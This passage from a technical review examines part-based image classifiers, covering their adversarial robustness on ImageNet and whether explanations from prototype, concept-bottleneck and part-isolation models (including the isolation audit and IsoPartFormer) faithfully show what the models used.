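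The rest of the training recipe mattered more than the part labels. The best earlier ResNet-50 in Li and colleagues' comparison averaged 17.1% over the four attacks. Their baseline, trained without part labels, beat it by 2.2 points.

A second experiment, on 200 ImageNet categories with a related network, ResNeXt-50, gave a similar gain at 4/255, from 48.0% to 48.9%. MPM also did slightly better on unattacked images. With adversarial training, its average accuracy over 15 corruptions such as noise and blur was 36.4%, compared with 34.9% for the baseline. On four collections of unusual images, including sketches and repainted photographs, it averaged 25.2%, compared with the baseline's 24.6%.

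### Explicit and implicit parts under one recipe

Li and colleagues also trained a model with Sitawarin and colleagues' two-stage design, using the same data and training recipe. This is the most direct comparison available between a classifier that decides from named parts and one that uses them only in training. The table also includes weaker versions of MPM.

| Model | Parameters in use (millions) | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
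|---|---|---|---|---|
| No part labels | 25.6 | 67.1 | 38.1 | 12.6 |
| Two-stage model | 60.9 | 67.3 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| MPM | 25.6 | 67.8 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
| Part labels on the last block only | 25.6 | 67.3 | 36.9 | 8.8 |
| Part labels on the last two blocks | 25.6 | 67.6 | 37.1 | 11.7 |
| MPM without top-down connections | 25.6 | 67.4 | 36.9 | 11.7 |
| MPM without the category filter | 25.6 | 67.8 | 38.8 | 13.1 |
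| MPM with hand-drawn masks only | 25.6 | 65.5 | 33.0 | 9.4 |

At 4/255, MPM beat the two-stage model by 0.4 points with less than half the parameters. Li and colleagues put the sampling error below 0.5 points, but that figure applies to the average over four attacks. For a single accuracy of about 39% on 10,000 images, the 95% margin is

1.96 · √(0.39 × 0.61 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0096

or about one point either way. The margin on a difference can be smaller when both models face the same images, because images that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. It is then roughly

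1.96 · √(D / 10,000)

where D is the share of images that only one of the two models gets right. A lead of 0.4 points exceeds this margin only if D is below about 4%, and two separately trained networks probably differ more than that. MPM's lead of 1.0 point over the baseline needs D to be below 26%, which is much more plausible. Neither calculation covers the variation between training runs, for which Li and colleagues give no figures.

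The two-stage model and MPM are about equally robust, so the gain does not require an explicit part stage. It does depend on how the labels enter the network. All three versions of MPM with fewer grids or no top-down connections scored at least a point below the baseline at 4/255. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that every element of the design contributes. But labels on a single block lowered the score, whereas one would expect them to help a little if learning about parts by itself made features robust.

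The two-stage model also gets part labels only at the end of the network, and it beat the version of MPM with labels on the last block by 1.8 points at 4/255 and 4.2 points at 8/255. An explicit stage may therefore make better use of coarse labels, but the two-stage model's 35 million extra parameters could also explain its lead.

Without the pseudo-labels, when only the 100,000 images with hand-drawn masks had part labels, adversarial accuracy fell to 33.0%, five points below the baseline. Li and colleagues suspect that the network overfitted to the annotated images. MPM lost only 0.3 points without the category filter, a difference within the sampling error.

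Li and colleagues also retrained MPM against attacks of size 8/255, restricted its answers to the same categories as the older part models, and compared it with their published results. At that attack size, MPM scored 43.7% in the comparison with the model of Sitawarin and colleagues, which scored 39.4%, and 18.9% in the comparison with ROCK, which scored 17.3%. However, MPM was trained on all of ImageNet and the older models on a small fraction of it, and Li and colleagues warn that the results are not directly comparable.

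### Human-like errors

MPM's designers hoped that learning about parts would make a network's mistakes more like people's. They measured this by error consistency, on distorted photographs that people had also classified:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement is the share of images that the model and the person both get right or both get wrong. Chance agreement is the share expected from their accuracies if their errors were unrelated.

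| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| No part labels | 0.195 | 0.252 |
| Part labels | 0.204 | 0.261 |

Part labels added 0.009 with either kind of training, while adversarial training added 0.057, about six-sevenths of the total improvement. Li and colleagues see this as support for the idea that human vision works through a hierarchy of parts, but a difference of 0.009 is weak evidence for it.

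Adversarial training does not bring networks close to human judgement either. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two robust classifiers labelled differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers involved matched a person's choice about half the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched it about 86% of the time.

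Two models that always give opposite answers must average 50%, so the classifiers' score is weaker evidence against them than it seems. A fairer test involved 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues did not test MPM, but its small gain in error consistency gives little reason to expect that part labels would close such a gap.

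### Why finer labels could help

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) offer a theoretical reason why more detailed labels might make a network robust. They study a two-layer network that sorts points in d-dimensional space into two classes. The points form k clusters, some positive and the rest negative. The cluster centres μ₁ to μₖ are perpendicular to one another and have length √d, and each point is a centre plus random noise. Each cluster stands for one feature that is enough to identify the class.

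If the network learns only from the two class labels, gradient descent (the usual training method) leads it to lump together the features of each class. Up to a constant factor, its output is close to

f(x) = max(0, Σ₊ μⱼ · x) − max(0, Σ₋ μⱼ · x)

where Σ₊ runs over the positive clusters and Σ₋ over the negative ones. This is enough to classify clean data almost perfectly. At the centre of a positive cluster, the first sum is d and the second is 0.

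But an attacker can subtract ε times each positive centre from the input and add ε times each negative one. The output then falls from d to d(1 − εk), which reaches zero when ε = 1/k. The change has length ε√(kd), which equals √(d/k) at that ε, so the attack needed to defeat the network gets smaller as the network lumps more features together.

A network with a separate unit for each cluster is harder to fool than one that averages its features, because the attacker has to make an input from one cluster look like it came from another. Ignoring noise, this takes a change of at least √(d/2), half the distance between two cluster centres. With 50 clusters, an attack one-fifth as large fools the averaging network. Li, Pan and colleagues proved that gradient descent finds the network with separate units if the training labels identify the cluster instead of just the class.

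The same pattern appeared with real images. One experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, which were merged into two groups of five. A network trained on all ten labels resisted attacks on the two-way question better than one trained only on the two groups. The same was true for classifying handwritten digits as odd or even.

The team regards the gains from part labels as consistent with its theory, but the theory matches the use of part labels only loosely. Each point in the theory belongs to one cluster, whereas a photograph of a car shows wheels, windows and doors together. Clusters are therefore more like subcategories than parts, and the experiments also used finer categories. The proof requires the number of dimensions to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰. It also depends on how training proceeds. Finer labels make a robust solution easier to find, but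 Li, Pan and colleagues construct a network that fits the cluster labels almost perfectly and is still as fragile as the averaging one.

The theory also fits named-part models better than MPM in one respect. In the proof, the network makes its two-way decision by adding up the probabilities of the clusters, which are the finer labels. MPM discards its part outputs, so part labels can help only by improving the features those outputs are computed from. ImageNet's 1,000 categories are already fairly fine labels, which may be why adding part labels helps so little there.

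### Adversarial accuracy on ImageNet in 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of models that resist adversarial attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the leaderboard's 30 ImageNet models and found an average adversarial accuracy of 46.7% at a perturbation size of 4/255. The best model, a version of the Swin-L transformer, scored 62.1%. The leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024.

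It also lacks the higher score of 71.0% that Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reported in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. Their model was a vision transformer with about a billion parameters, trained on more than a billion captioned web images. To reduce computation, they trained mostly on shrunken images with two-step attacks, then finished with a short period of full-sized images and three-step attacks.

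| Model | Parameters (millions) | Clean | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no part labels | 25.6 | 67.1 | 38.1 |
| MPM | 25.6 | 67.8 | 39.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 | 71.0 | 42.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 | 74.7 | 49.7 |
| Best on RobustBench (Swin-L) | about 197 | 78.8 | 62.1 |
| Largest model of Wang and colleagues | 1,013 | 83.9 | 71.0 |

The scores come from different samples of ImageNet's validation images, so differences of a point or two between teams mean little. But MPM scores 23 points below the best model on RobustBench and 32 below Wang and colleagues' model, and part labels added one point.

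Size explains only some of the gap. Among the models that Wang and colleagues list, Swin-B, a smaller version of Swin-L, reaches 56.2% with 88 million parameters, while RobArch-L reaches only 48.9% with 104 million. Newer designs also help. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found that small changes significantly affected robustness, most notably replacing the single step that cuts an image into patches with a few convolutional layers. More data helps too. When Wang and colleagues replaced ImageNet-1K with a version containing about 13 million images, without training for longer, adversarial accuracy under a PGD attack rose by 1.4 points.

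Adversarially robust models are less accurate on clean images, and part labels recover little of that loss. Bunzel calculates that the ImageNet models on RobustBench have on average 8.5 points less clean accuracy than ordinary models with the same architecture. Training with part labels in MPM raised clean accuracy by 0.7 points. Li and colleagues tested this only on ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50, so it is unclear whether a transformer that already withstands 60 or 70% of attacks would gain even that much.

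## Whether part-based explanations show what the model used

Part labels add about one point of robustness on ImageNet, but engineers also build an explicit part stage so that people can inspect the parts to see why the model made its decision. This requires a faithful explanation, meaning one that shows what the model used. In a two-stage named-part model, the final classifier receives only the part maps, so its decision certainly depends on them, but it is less clear what the maps depend on.

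### Part names that already contain the answer

In the model of Sitawarin and colleagues and in ROCK, the rule-based model of Li and colleagues, each part name belongs to a single category. An explanation from such a model might read "this is a bird because it has a bird's head, a bird's wing and a bird's tail".

Let Y be the category of an image and M the correct name of any one part in it. Then

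H(Y | M) = 0

where H, the entropy, measures the uncertainty that remains about Y once M is known. One correctly named part settles the category, which leaves the second stage nothing to work out. If six equally common categories shared the label "head", naming a head would leave log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, of uncertainty. The model would then need other parts, or their arrangement, to decide.

One of Sitawarin and colleagues' design principles was that the category should be easy to obtain from the masks of a correct segmenter. The segmenter therefore has to choose between "bird head" and "quadruped head", and in doing so it performs most of the recognition that the explanation was meant to explain. This happens inside a ResNet-50 whose hidden layers are no easier to interpret than those of an ordinary classifier.

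The part maps help users find errors. If the model mistakes a heron for a quadruped, a user can see which regions it mislabeled. But the maps do not show whether the model labeled the head based on the beak, the wing feathers or the water behind the bird.

### Extra information in soft scores

Concept bottleneck models are similar to named-part models, and researchers have studied their explanations more thoroughly. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes how a concept predictor scores the image for concepts that people have labelled, such as "has a black bill", and a label predictor then classifies the image from these scores. The label predictor receives only zeros and ones in a hard model, and probabilities in a soft model.

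The probabilities can carry more than their names suggest. The same work measures the excess as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the category, c the hard concepts and ĉ the soft ones. Suppose that every image shows wheels, and that half of the images are cars and half are trucks. The hard value is always 1, so one bit of uncertainty about the category remains. If the concept predictor gives wheels a probability of 0.90 on cars and 0.95 on trucks, the label predictor can separate the two perfectly. The excess is then one bit, although a user would see only that the model is confident about wheels in both cases.

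This concept leakage can occur even when the concepts are irrelevant. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an experiment in which a model sorts handwritten digits into odd and even with only two concepts active. It also shows that uninformative or even empty concepts can lead to accurate classification. This happens because soft scores project the image onto a few dimensions, and a projection preserves some of the image's structure whatever the dimensions are called. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes scores that carry information about other concepts from scores that carry information about the category beyond what the true concept would give. It adds a third route, in which the label predictor receives features that bypass the concepts.

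Rounding the scores removes the fine differences. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this an ad hoc way to impose the bottleneck that the soft model lacks. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) cites earlier evidence that leakage can occur even without soft scores, so rounding does not fully solve the problem.

The part maps of Sitawarin and colleagues are also soft, and the classification loss trains both the segmenter and the small classifier. The segmenter can therefore learn to encode evidence about the category in small differences between probabilities. This would raise the segmentation loss only slightly, because the usual penalty for a pixel whose correct label has probability p is −ln p, which rises from 0.05 to 0.11 as p falls from 0.95 to 0.90.

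The maps can carry such evidence, since the bounding-box model still reached 78.1% accuracy without part labels, when its maps had no fixed meaning. Part labels leave less room for this evidence and also make it less necessary, because a part's name already identifies the category. Concept leakage would be a greater worry in a model whose categories shared part names, and that model's explanations would also be worth more. ROCK gives each position one part label but scores its rules by adding up soft probabilities, so it is not fully hard either. However, no separate category loss trains its segmenter.

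### Prototype networks

Prototype networks do not use part names. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known one, ProtoPNet, which learns from image labels alone and compares regions of a new image with regions of training images. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives an example of such an explanation: a bird is a clay-colored sparrow because its head looks like a prototypical head of that species and its wing bars look like prototypical wing bars.

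The network works in four steps:

1. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors z.
2. For each learned prototype p, the model computes a similarity at every position: s = log((‖z − p‖ + 1) / (‖z − p‖ + ε)), where ε is a small constant.
3. It keeps the highest similarity for each prototype, wherever in the image it occurs.
4. A final layer adds up these values with learned weights to score each category.

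Each prototype belongs to one category. Near the end of training, the program replaces it with the closest feature vector from that category's training images, so that a user can look at the matching patch. The similarity score rises steeply as an image's feature vector gets closer to the prototype. A score of 4, which is very high in practice, corresponds to a distance of about 0.02.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argued in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that such an explanation works only if the network and a person agree about what looks similar. They tested whether what looks similar to a person is also similar to the network, and vice versa, on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species.

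In one experiment, researchers altered small regions of a photograph by at most 8/255 per pixel value, so that a prototype of a bird's head matched the bird's stomach instead. The prototype matched the stomach even more closely than it had originally matched the head, and the network still named the species correctly. A user would have received an absurd explanation for a correct answer. But this was an adversarial attack on the explanation, so the experiment does not show how often prototypes match the wrong part in ordinary photographs.

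In the other experiment, which needs no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression to the images of 100 of the 200 species and trained ProtoPNets on the mixture. When they gave the networks uncompressed test images of those species, the similarity scores dropped sharply, although a person can hardly see the difference. The networks had learned to use the compression as a clue to the species. The explanation still showed one bird's head next to another, without indicating that compression was part of the match. The team does not dispute that prototypes are generally useful, and found that adversarial training and varied training images made the explanations more robust but reduced accuracy somewhat.

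### Consistency and stability scores

A few striking failures do not show how common the problem is. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, therefore scored every prototype against CUB's labelled points for 15 body parts. They placed a box of 72 by 72 pixels around the peak of a prototype's activation and recorded which labelled parts fell inside it. If aᵢ is the share of a species' test images in which part i is in the box, the prototype counts as consistent when

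max over i of aᵢ ≥ 0.8

The consistency score is the share of prototypes that pass. The stability score measures how often the list of parts in the box stays the same when random noise is added to each image.

ProtoPNet's consistency ranged from 15.1% to 31.6% across five convolutional networks, so at least two-thirds of its prototypes did not consistently match one body part. Its stability ranged from 53.8% to 60.4%. One prototype of the yellow-billed cuckoo matched the head in 97% of the images, while another matched the wing, belly or feet, depending on the image.

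Huang and colleagues attributed part of the problem to deep features that no longer match positions in the image. Shallow layers preserve location better because their receptive fields are smaller, so the team added a loss that makes the similarities between positions in the deep layer resemble those in a shallow layer. They also let each prototype contribute only to its own category. Together with other training changes, this raised consistency to between 56.5% and 72.0% and improved accuracy. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) reports further gains of 4 to 9 points in consistency on four networks.

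A prototype can score perfectly on consistency and still mislead. Its peak may always fall on the head, even though the feature vector there also contains the colour of the wings. The score measures only where the peak falls, while faithfulness also depends on which parts of the image contributed to the feature vector at that location.

Newer designs have not removed this gap. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, form prototypes by clustering the features of large pretrained vision models, which makes them more varied but leaves the mixing inside those models untouched. Alehdaghi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, in *Beyond Patches*, pool deep features under learned part masks. Their network, PCMNet, scores the categories as

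o = W₁ᵀz + W₂ᵀg + b

where z holds the similarities between parts and learned concepts, and g holds features from outside the parts. The second term is a bypass of the kind found in some concept bottleneck models, because evidence in g reaches the decision without going through any part.

To test faithfulness, Alehdaghi and colleagues delete the most active concepts from z and measure how far the model's confidence falls. A large fall shows that the decision used those concepts. But the test leaves the image unchanged, so it can't show whether the concept for a car's headlight got its information from the headlight.

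### One part standing for the whole

*Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the features at a part's location mainly describe that part. Metonymy is using one thing to stand for another connected with it, as when "the crown" means the monarchy. In a vision model, the features at a bird's wing might stand for the whole bird. The result is leakage, in which evidence credited to one part comes from elsewhere in the image.

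The team compared two ways of getting features for a part from a pretrained vision transformer. Late masking, which most part-based explanations use, runs the whole image through the model and then averages the patch tokens inside the part. Early masking lets the tokens of a part attend only to one another in every layer, so they receive no information from other parts.

They then trained a linear probe on each part's features to predict labelled attributes, such as the colour of the wing or the shape of the bill. For the attributes of part g, part specificity is

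PS_g = (mean precision using part g) − (mean precision using the other parts)

A specificity near zero means the wing predicts the shape of the bill almost as well as the head does. This could happen without leakage, because birds with a certain wing often have a certain bill. Early masking preserves these correlations, so a higher specificity under early masking points to leakage in the late-masked features.

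| Model | Birds, late masking | Birds, early masking | Faces, late masking | Faces, early masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| Masked autoencoder | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

Early masking raised specificity in every model that the team could test both ways. Specificity was 4 to 15 times as high on faces and 1.2 to 3.7 times as high on birds. The smaller effect on birds makes sense because a bird's head and wing often share colours, whereas whether someone wears a hat reveals little about whether they are smiling. The damage that isolating parts does to a model trained on whole images is unlikely to explain the result. If early masking made all features worse, precision would fall for both the right part and the wrong parts, and the gap between them would tend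 to shrink.

DINO models group patches by part well enough to segment images, but a wing token that is most similar to other wing tokens can still hold a good deal of information about the head. A clustering algorithm groups tokens by similarity, so it can miss this information even when a linear probe can detect it.

Aniraj and colleagues also tested chest X-rays, where a model might detect a disease from a drainage tube instead of the affected tissue. They measured how often the part that most strongly predicted a finding overlapped the region that radiologists had marked. With RAD-DINO, a model trained on X-rays, the two overlapped in 53% of cases with late masking and 62% with early masking. This is a lenient measure, because a single shared pixel counts as overlap. Some findings also have few images. The pneumothorax scores rose from 40% to 90%, but they are all multiples of ten, which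 suggests about ten cases.

Their remedy is a model with two passes. The first finds parts in the whole image, and the second processes each part separately. This takes roughly twice the computation. They tried three kinds of mask between the passes. Soft masks use probabilities, so other regions still contribute slightly. Hard masks assign each patch to one part. The third kind uses hard masks to compute the answer but soft ones to compute the gradient for training.

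| Masks in the second pass | X-rays: overlap with marked region | Birds: specificity | Faces: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second pass | 0.58 | 0.035 | 0.017 |
| Soft | 0.28 | 0.046 | 0.167 |
| Hard | 0.56 | 0.052 | 0.163 |
| Hard, with soft gradient | 0.76 | 0.056 | 0.167 |

Soft masks did worst by far on the X-rays, which Aniraj and colleagues attribute to gradients flowing across part boundaries. But the best version also uses soft gradients, so a likelier cause is the faint signals that soft masks let through when the model computes its answer. On faces, soft masks did as well as the best version. The experiment is only indirect evidence about named-part models, because these masks control attention, whereas Sitawarin and colleagues pass soft part maps to a classifier. It does show that a model can exploit low probabilities.

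### The isolation audit

Predicting an attribute from the wrong part is different from classifying an image with leaked evidence. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) measured how much existing classifiers depend on leaked evidence. Their audit needs no part labels and applies to any vision transformer that explains its decisions through image regions.

Suppose that a model explains its decision on image x through regions R₁ to R_N, and let eₙ(x) be the evidence it reports for region Rₙ. Tomczyk and colleagues call the explanation region-faithful if the model computes each eₙ from the pixels of Rₙ alone. They encode a region in isolation by removing every patch token outside it before the first layer, leaving only the region's own tokens and the extra tokens that belong to no patch. The audit has three parts:

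1. *Isolate.* Classify the test images with the trained weights unchanged, but encode each explained region in isolation. The regions and the decision rule stay as the model's developers published them.
2. *Retrain.* Train the last four blocks and the final classification layers on isolated regions, then test again.
3. *Remove pixels.* Leave the model alone and edit the image, replacing pixels with their mean colour, a blurred copy or noise.

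For the third part, let xₙ be the image with every region except Rₙ removed, and x₋ₙ the image with only Rₙ removed. Two ratios summarise the results:

cross-part conflation = Σₙ |eₙ(xₙ) − eₙ(x)| / Σₙ |eₙ(x)|

retained evidence = Σₙ |eₙ(x₋ₙ)| / Σₙ |eₙ(x)|

Conflation measures how much the evidence for a part changes when the other parts are removed. Retained evidence is the share of that evidence that remains when the part itself is removed. If a bird's head has 10 units of evidence, 2 from its own pixels and 8 from the rest of the bird, both measures are 80%.

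The table gives the results on CUB. The last two columns use the mean colour as the replacement. PDiscoFormer, an earlier model by members of Aniraj's team, learns its parts without labels. ProtoPFormer and ProtoViT are prototype networks for transformers, and the ProtoPNet here also runs on a transformer. SOP (Sum-of-Parts) is designed to encode groups of features separately.

| Model | Accuracy as published | Isolated | Isolated and retrained | Conflation | Retained evidence |
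|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 | 49.0 | 83.7 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 | 33.9 | 83.7 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 | 9.8 | 82.5 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 | 42.8 | 66.0 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 89.2 | 56.6 | 80.3 | 20.7 | 85.6 |
| SOP | 80.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 | 1.7 | 11.6 |

Every part or prototype model lost at least 32 points when its regions could no longer exchange information. When a part's pixels were replaced, these models retained 62% to 108% of the evidence for that part across the three kinds of replacement. The 108% came from PDiscoFormer, where blurring the parts increased the evidence for them.

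Retained evidence can differ from the share that leaked. Suppose a model can recognise a species from either the head's own pixels or the rest of the bird, with either alone giving the full 10 units. Removing the head then leaves 10 units, and so does removing everything else. Retained evidence is 100% and conflation is zero, although the model may well have used the head. The high figures still show that the reported evidence hardly depends on whether the part is visible, which is a problem in itself for an explanation that points at the part.

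ProtoViT's low conflation is probably misleading for another reason. Its explained regions cover only 16% of the image, and the formula removes only the other explained regions, so most of the image remains. SOP's low conflation also calls for caution because its groups overlap almost completely. Removing the other groups therefore takes away few of a group's pixels, and the groups do not explain separate regions.

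### Isolated regions as unfamiliar inputs

A model trained only on images of whole birds may fail on an isolated wing just because the input is unfamiliar. If so, the drop from 88.8% to 55.9% would be due as much to the test's unfamiliar images as to the model.

Tomczyk and colleagues ran several controls. Encoding the whole image as a single region reproduced the published accuracy of most models, so the procedure itself barely lowers accuracy. Blocking attention between regions had exactly the same effect as removing tokens. The model by Zhu and colleagues scored 87.8% when its regions were merged into one, and its accuracy fell steadily to 56.5% as the number of regions rose to five.

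These controls rule out a fault in the procedure, but not the possibility that the model does worse on smaller fragments because they are less familiar inputs. Splitting the same patches into five compact chunks, without regard to the model's own parts, lowered accuracy to 64.3%. This shows that almost any division of the bird lowers the model's accuracy.

Retraining addresses the objection more directly, because it lets the model adapt to isolated regions. PDiscoFormer recovered 29 of the 33 points it had lost, so its parts contain nearly enough information to identify the species. ProtoPNet recovered only 12 of 40. Retraining more of the model does not necessarily help. Retraining all twelve blocks of the model by Zhu and colleagues, instead of the last four, improved its fit to the training images but lowered its test score from 80.3% to 76.8%.

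Region size also matters. ProtoViT matches prototypes to neighbourhoods of a few tokens, and its accuracy is only 22.3% when all of its regions are encoded together as one. When Tomczyk and colleagues retrained it with larger parts, its accuracy rose from 15.4% to 44.8%, still 38 points below that of the published model.

Retraining can show whether isolated parts can support the decision, but not what the original model used, because it produces a different model. PDiscoFormer's recovery to 85.1% therefore suggests that its parts are informative, but doesn't support its original explanations. Those have to be judged by the pixel tests, which keep the weights fixed and find that two-thirds of the evidence remains when the part is removed. The team itself warns against reading the loss of accuracy as the share of the decision that leaks.

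Another result suggests that part labels in such models can be badly wrong. With a much larger backbone, the model by Zhu and colleagues scored 90.0% when it received only the patches it had assigned to the background, and 9.3% when it received only the foreground. Tomczyk and colleagues conclude that the larger backbone places its evidence in background tokens, and that this evidence then passes to the foreground tokens. But in this test the background patches had no foreground tokens to draw on, and scenery alone seems unlikely to identify 200 species so well. The model uses its own prototypes to label patches as background, so it may have mislabeled much of the bird. Under either explanation, the evidence lies outside the highlighted parts.

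### A classifier that adds up isolated parts

Tomczyk and colleagues then built IsoPartFormer, which uses isolation from the start:

1. It separates the object from the background by clustering features from a frozen DINOv2 model, and crops the image to the object.
2. It divides the object into six parts, which it learned without part labels. During learning, each part also had to divide into smaller ones.
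3. It encodes each part from its own patches alone, with positions measured from the part's centre.
4. It also encodes every pair of parts together, so that evidence from a combination can count. Six parts give at most 15 pairs.
5. It compares each part and each pair with a learned prototype for every category.

For category c, part k and the pair of parts u and v contribute

z_c(k) = s · wₖ · (cos(fₖ, P_ck) − 1)

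z_c(u,v) = (s′ / E) · (cos(f_uv, Q_c,uv) − 1)

The vectors f are the encodings, P and Q are the prototypes, wₖ is the share of the object that part k covers, E is the number of pairs, and s and s′ are learned scales. The cosine is at most 1, so each term is zero for a perfect match and negative otherwise. A category's score is the sum of all its terms, and the model predicts the category with the highest score.

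To explain a decision, the model compares each term for the winning category with its average over the next three categories. The example below uses invented numbers, two parts, one rival category and scales of 10:

| Term | Weight | Cosine, winner | Cosine, rival | Term, winner | Term, rival | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.30 | −1.20 | 0.90 |
| Body | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.75 | −1.40 | −1.75 | 0.35 |
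| Head and body together | 1 | 0.85 | 0.80 | −1.50 | −2.00 | 0.50 |
| Sum | | | | −3.20 | −4.95 | 1.75 |

The head accounts for about half of the winning class's lead, although it covers less than a third of the bird. Pixels outside the head cannot affect the head's term as long as the division into parts stays the same.

To test such explanations, the team ranked the parts of each image by their claimed contribution, then removed them one at a time and ranked them by their actual effect on the decision. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.94 for IsoPartFormer and at most 0.34 for the other models. IsoPartFormer's high correlation largely follows from its design, because it sums separate terms, and removing a part removes only that part's terms and rescales the remaining pairs. A more informative comparison is with the same model trained with full attention, which has the same parts and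 the same kind of sum. When the team blanked a part's pixels instead of removing its tokens, IsoPartFormer scored 0.90 and the full-attention version 0.31. A sum of part terms therefore does not guarantee a faithful explanation if the terms themselves draw on the whole image.

Isolation also makes the effect of editing a part predictable. The team replaced the tokens of one part with those of the same part from a similar species, then exchanged the corresponding term in the original explanation. The edited explanation predicted the model's new decision every time, compared with 84% of the time for the full-attention version. In one example, the model classified a Brewer's blackbird as a red-winged blackbird after the team replaced its wing with that of a red-winged blackbird, which has a red shoulder patch.

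Isolation lowered accuracy only slightly, by 0.7 to 3.2 points on birds, aircraft and cars, compared with the same model under full attention. The larger version scored 91.9% on CUB, above every competitor in the table, but it uses a much bigger backbone. The version with a backbone the size of PDiscoFormer's still scored higher, at 90.7%. Finding the parts takes the most computation, and the whole system needs about 3.5 times as much computation as a plain classifier with the same backbone.

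### What isolation leaves unexplained

The guarantee holds only once the parts are fixed, and the program that finds them uses the whole image. When Tomczyk and colleagues replaced each image's background with one from another photograph and recomputed everything, IsoPartFormer changed its prediction for 21.5% of images, compared with 18.5% for the full-attention version. The new background had moved the crop or changed the bird's outline. Recomputing the parts after blanking one of them also reduced the agreement between claimed and actual effects from 0.93 to 0.62.

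The shapes of the parts seem unlikely to give IsoPartFormer hidden information about a bird's identity. When every part was painted in the mean colour but kept its outline, the model's part terms identified 0.7% of the birds, close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. The full-attention version still identified 37.5%.

The parts have no names, and they match anatomy only loosely. With six parts, their agreement with CUB's labelled points, measured by the adjusted Rand index, was 29 out of 100. A user therefore sees a region of the bird and has to decide whether to call it the breast or the belly. With ten parts, the match is closer and accuracy falls by less than a point.

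Encoding each part in isolation shows which part the evidence came from, but not which features of that part the network used, because each part's encoder is still a deep transformer. If the training images of one species had compression artefacts on the heads, the head's term could rely on them, and the explanation would still show two similar heads, as ProtoPNet's did. Hoffmann and colleagues' objection therefore still applies, though only within each part, because the network may match two parts for different reasons than a person would.

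### Whether people can use the explanations

A faithful explanation may still not help the person reading it. Tomczyk and colleagues tested this by showing 33 participants explanations from IsoPartFormer, PDiscoFormer, ProtoViT and Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM draws a heat map of the image regions that influenced an ordinary classifier. Each participant did two tasks, with three trials per method in each task.

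In the first task, participants saw explanations for four possible species, with the names hidden, and picked the one they thought belonged to the true species. The team also counted how often this choice matched the model's prediction. In the second task, participants saw one explanation and judged whether the model was right. The last column gives the average of their success rates on correct and incorrect predictions.

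| Explanation | Chose the true species | Matched the model's prediction | Judged whether the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 51.5% | 53.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 38.4% | 64.6% |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 46.5% | 54.7% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 33.3% | 50.8% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 50% |

IsoPartFormer came first in choosing the true species, but only its lead over PDiscoFormer was statistically significant (p = 0.02, compared with 0.81 against Grad-CAM and 0.65 against ProtoViT). The team did not correct for multiple comparisons. A standard correction for just the three comparisons in this task would lower the threshold to 0.05/3, or about 0.017, and the lead over PDiscoFormer would narrowly miss significance.

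When participants had to judge whether the model was right, they did best with Grad-CAM and scored close to chance with IsoPartFormer. This is the task that resembles practical use, because people who rely on a classifier need to know when to distrust it. Tomczyk and colleagues call the study a pilot and have a larger one under way.

The study also can't separate the effect of faithfulness from that of presentation, because the two models' explanations were laid out differently. IsoPartFormer's placed numbered parts beside a matching example and gave each part a percentage, while PDiscoFormer's showed a map of regions and a heat map. A fairer test would show people explanations from IsoPartFormer and its full-attention version in the same layout, so that they differed only in whether the evidence came from the highlighted parts.
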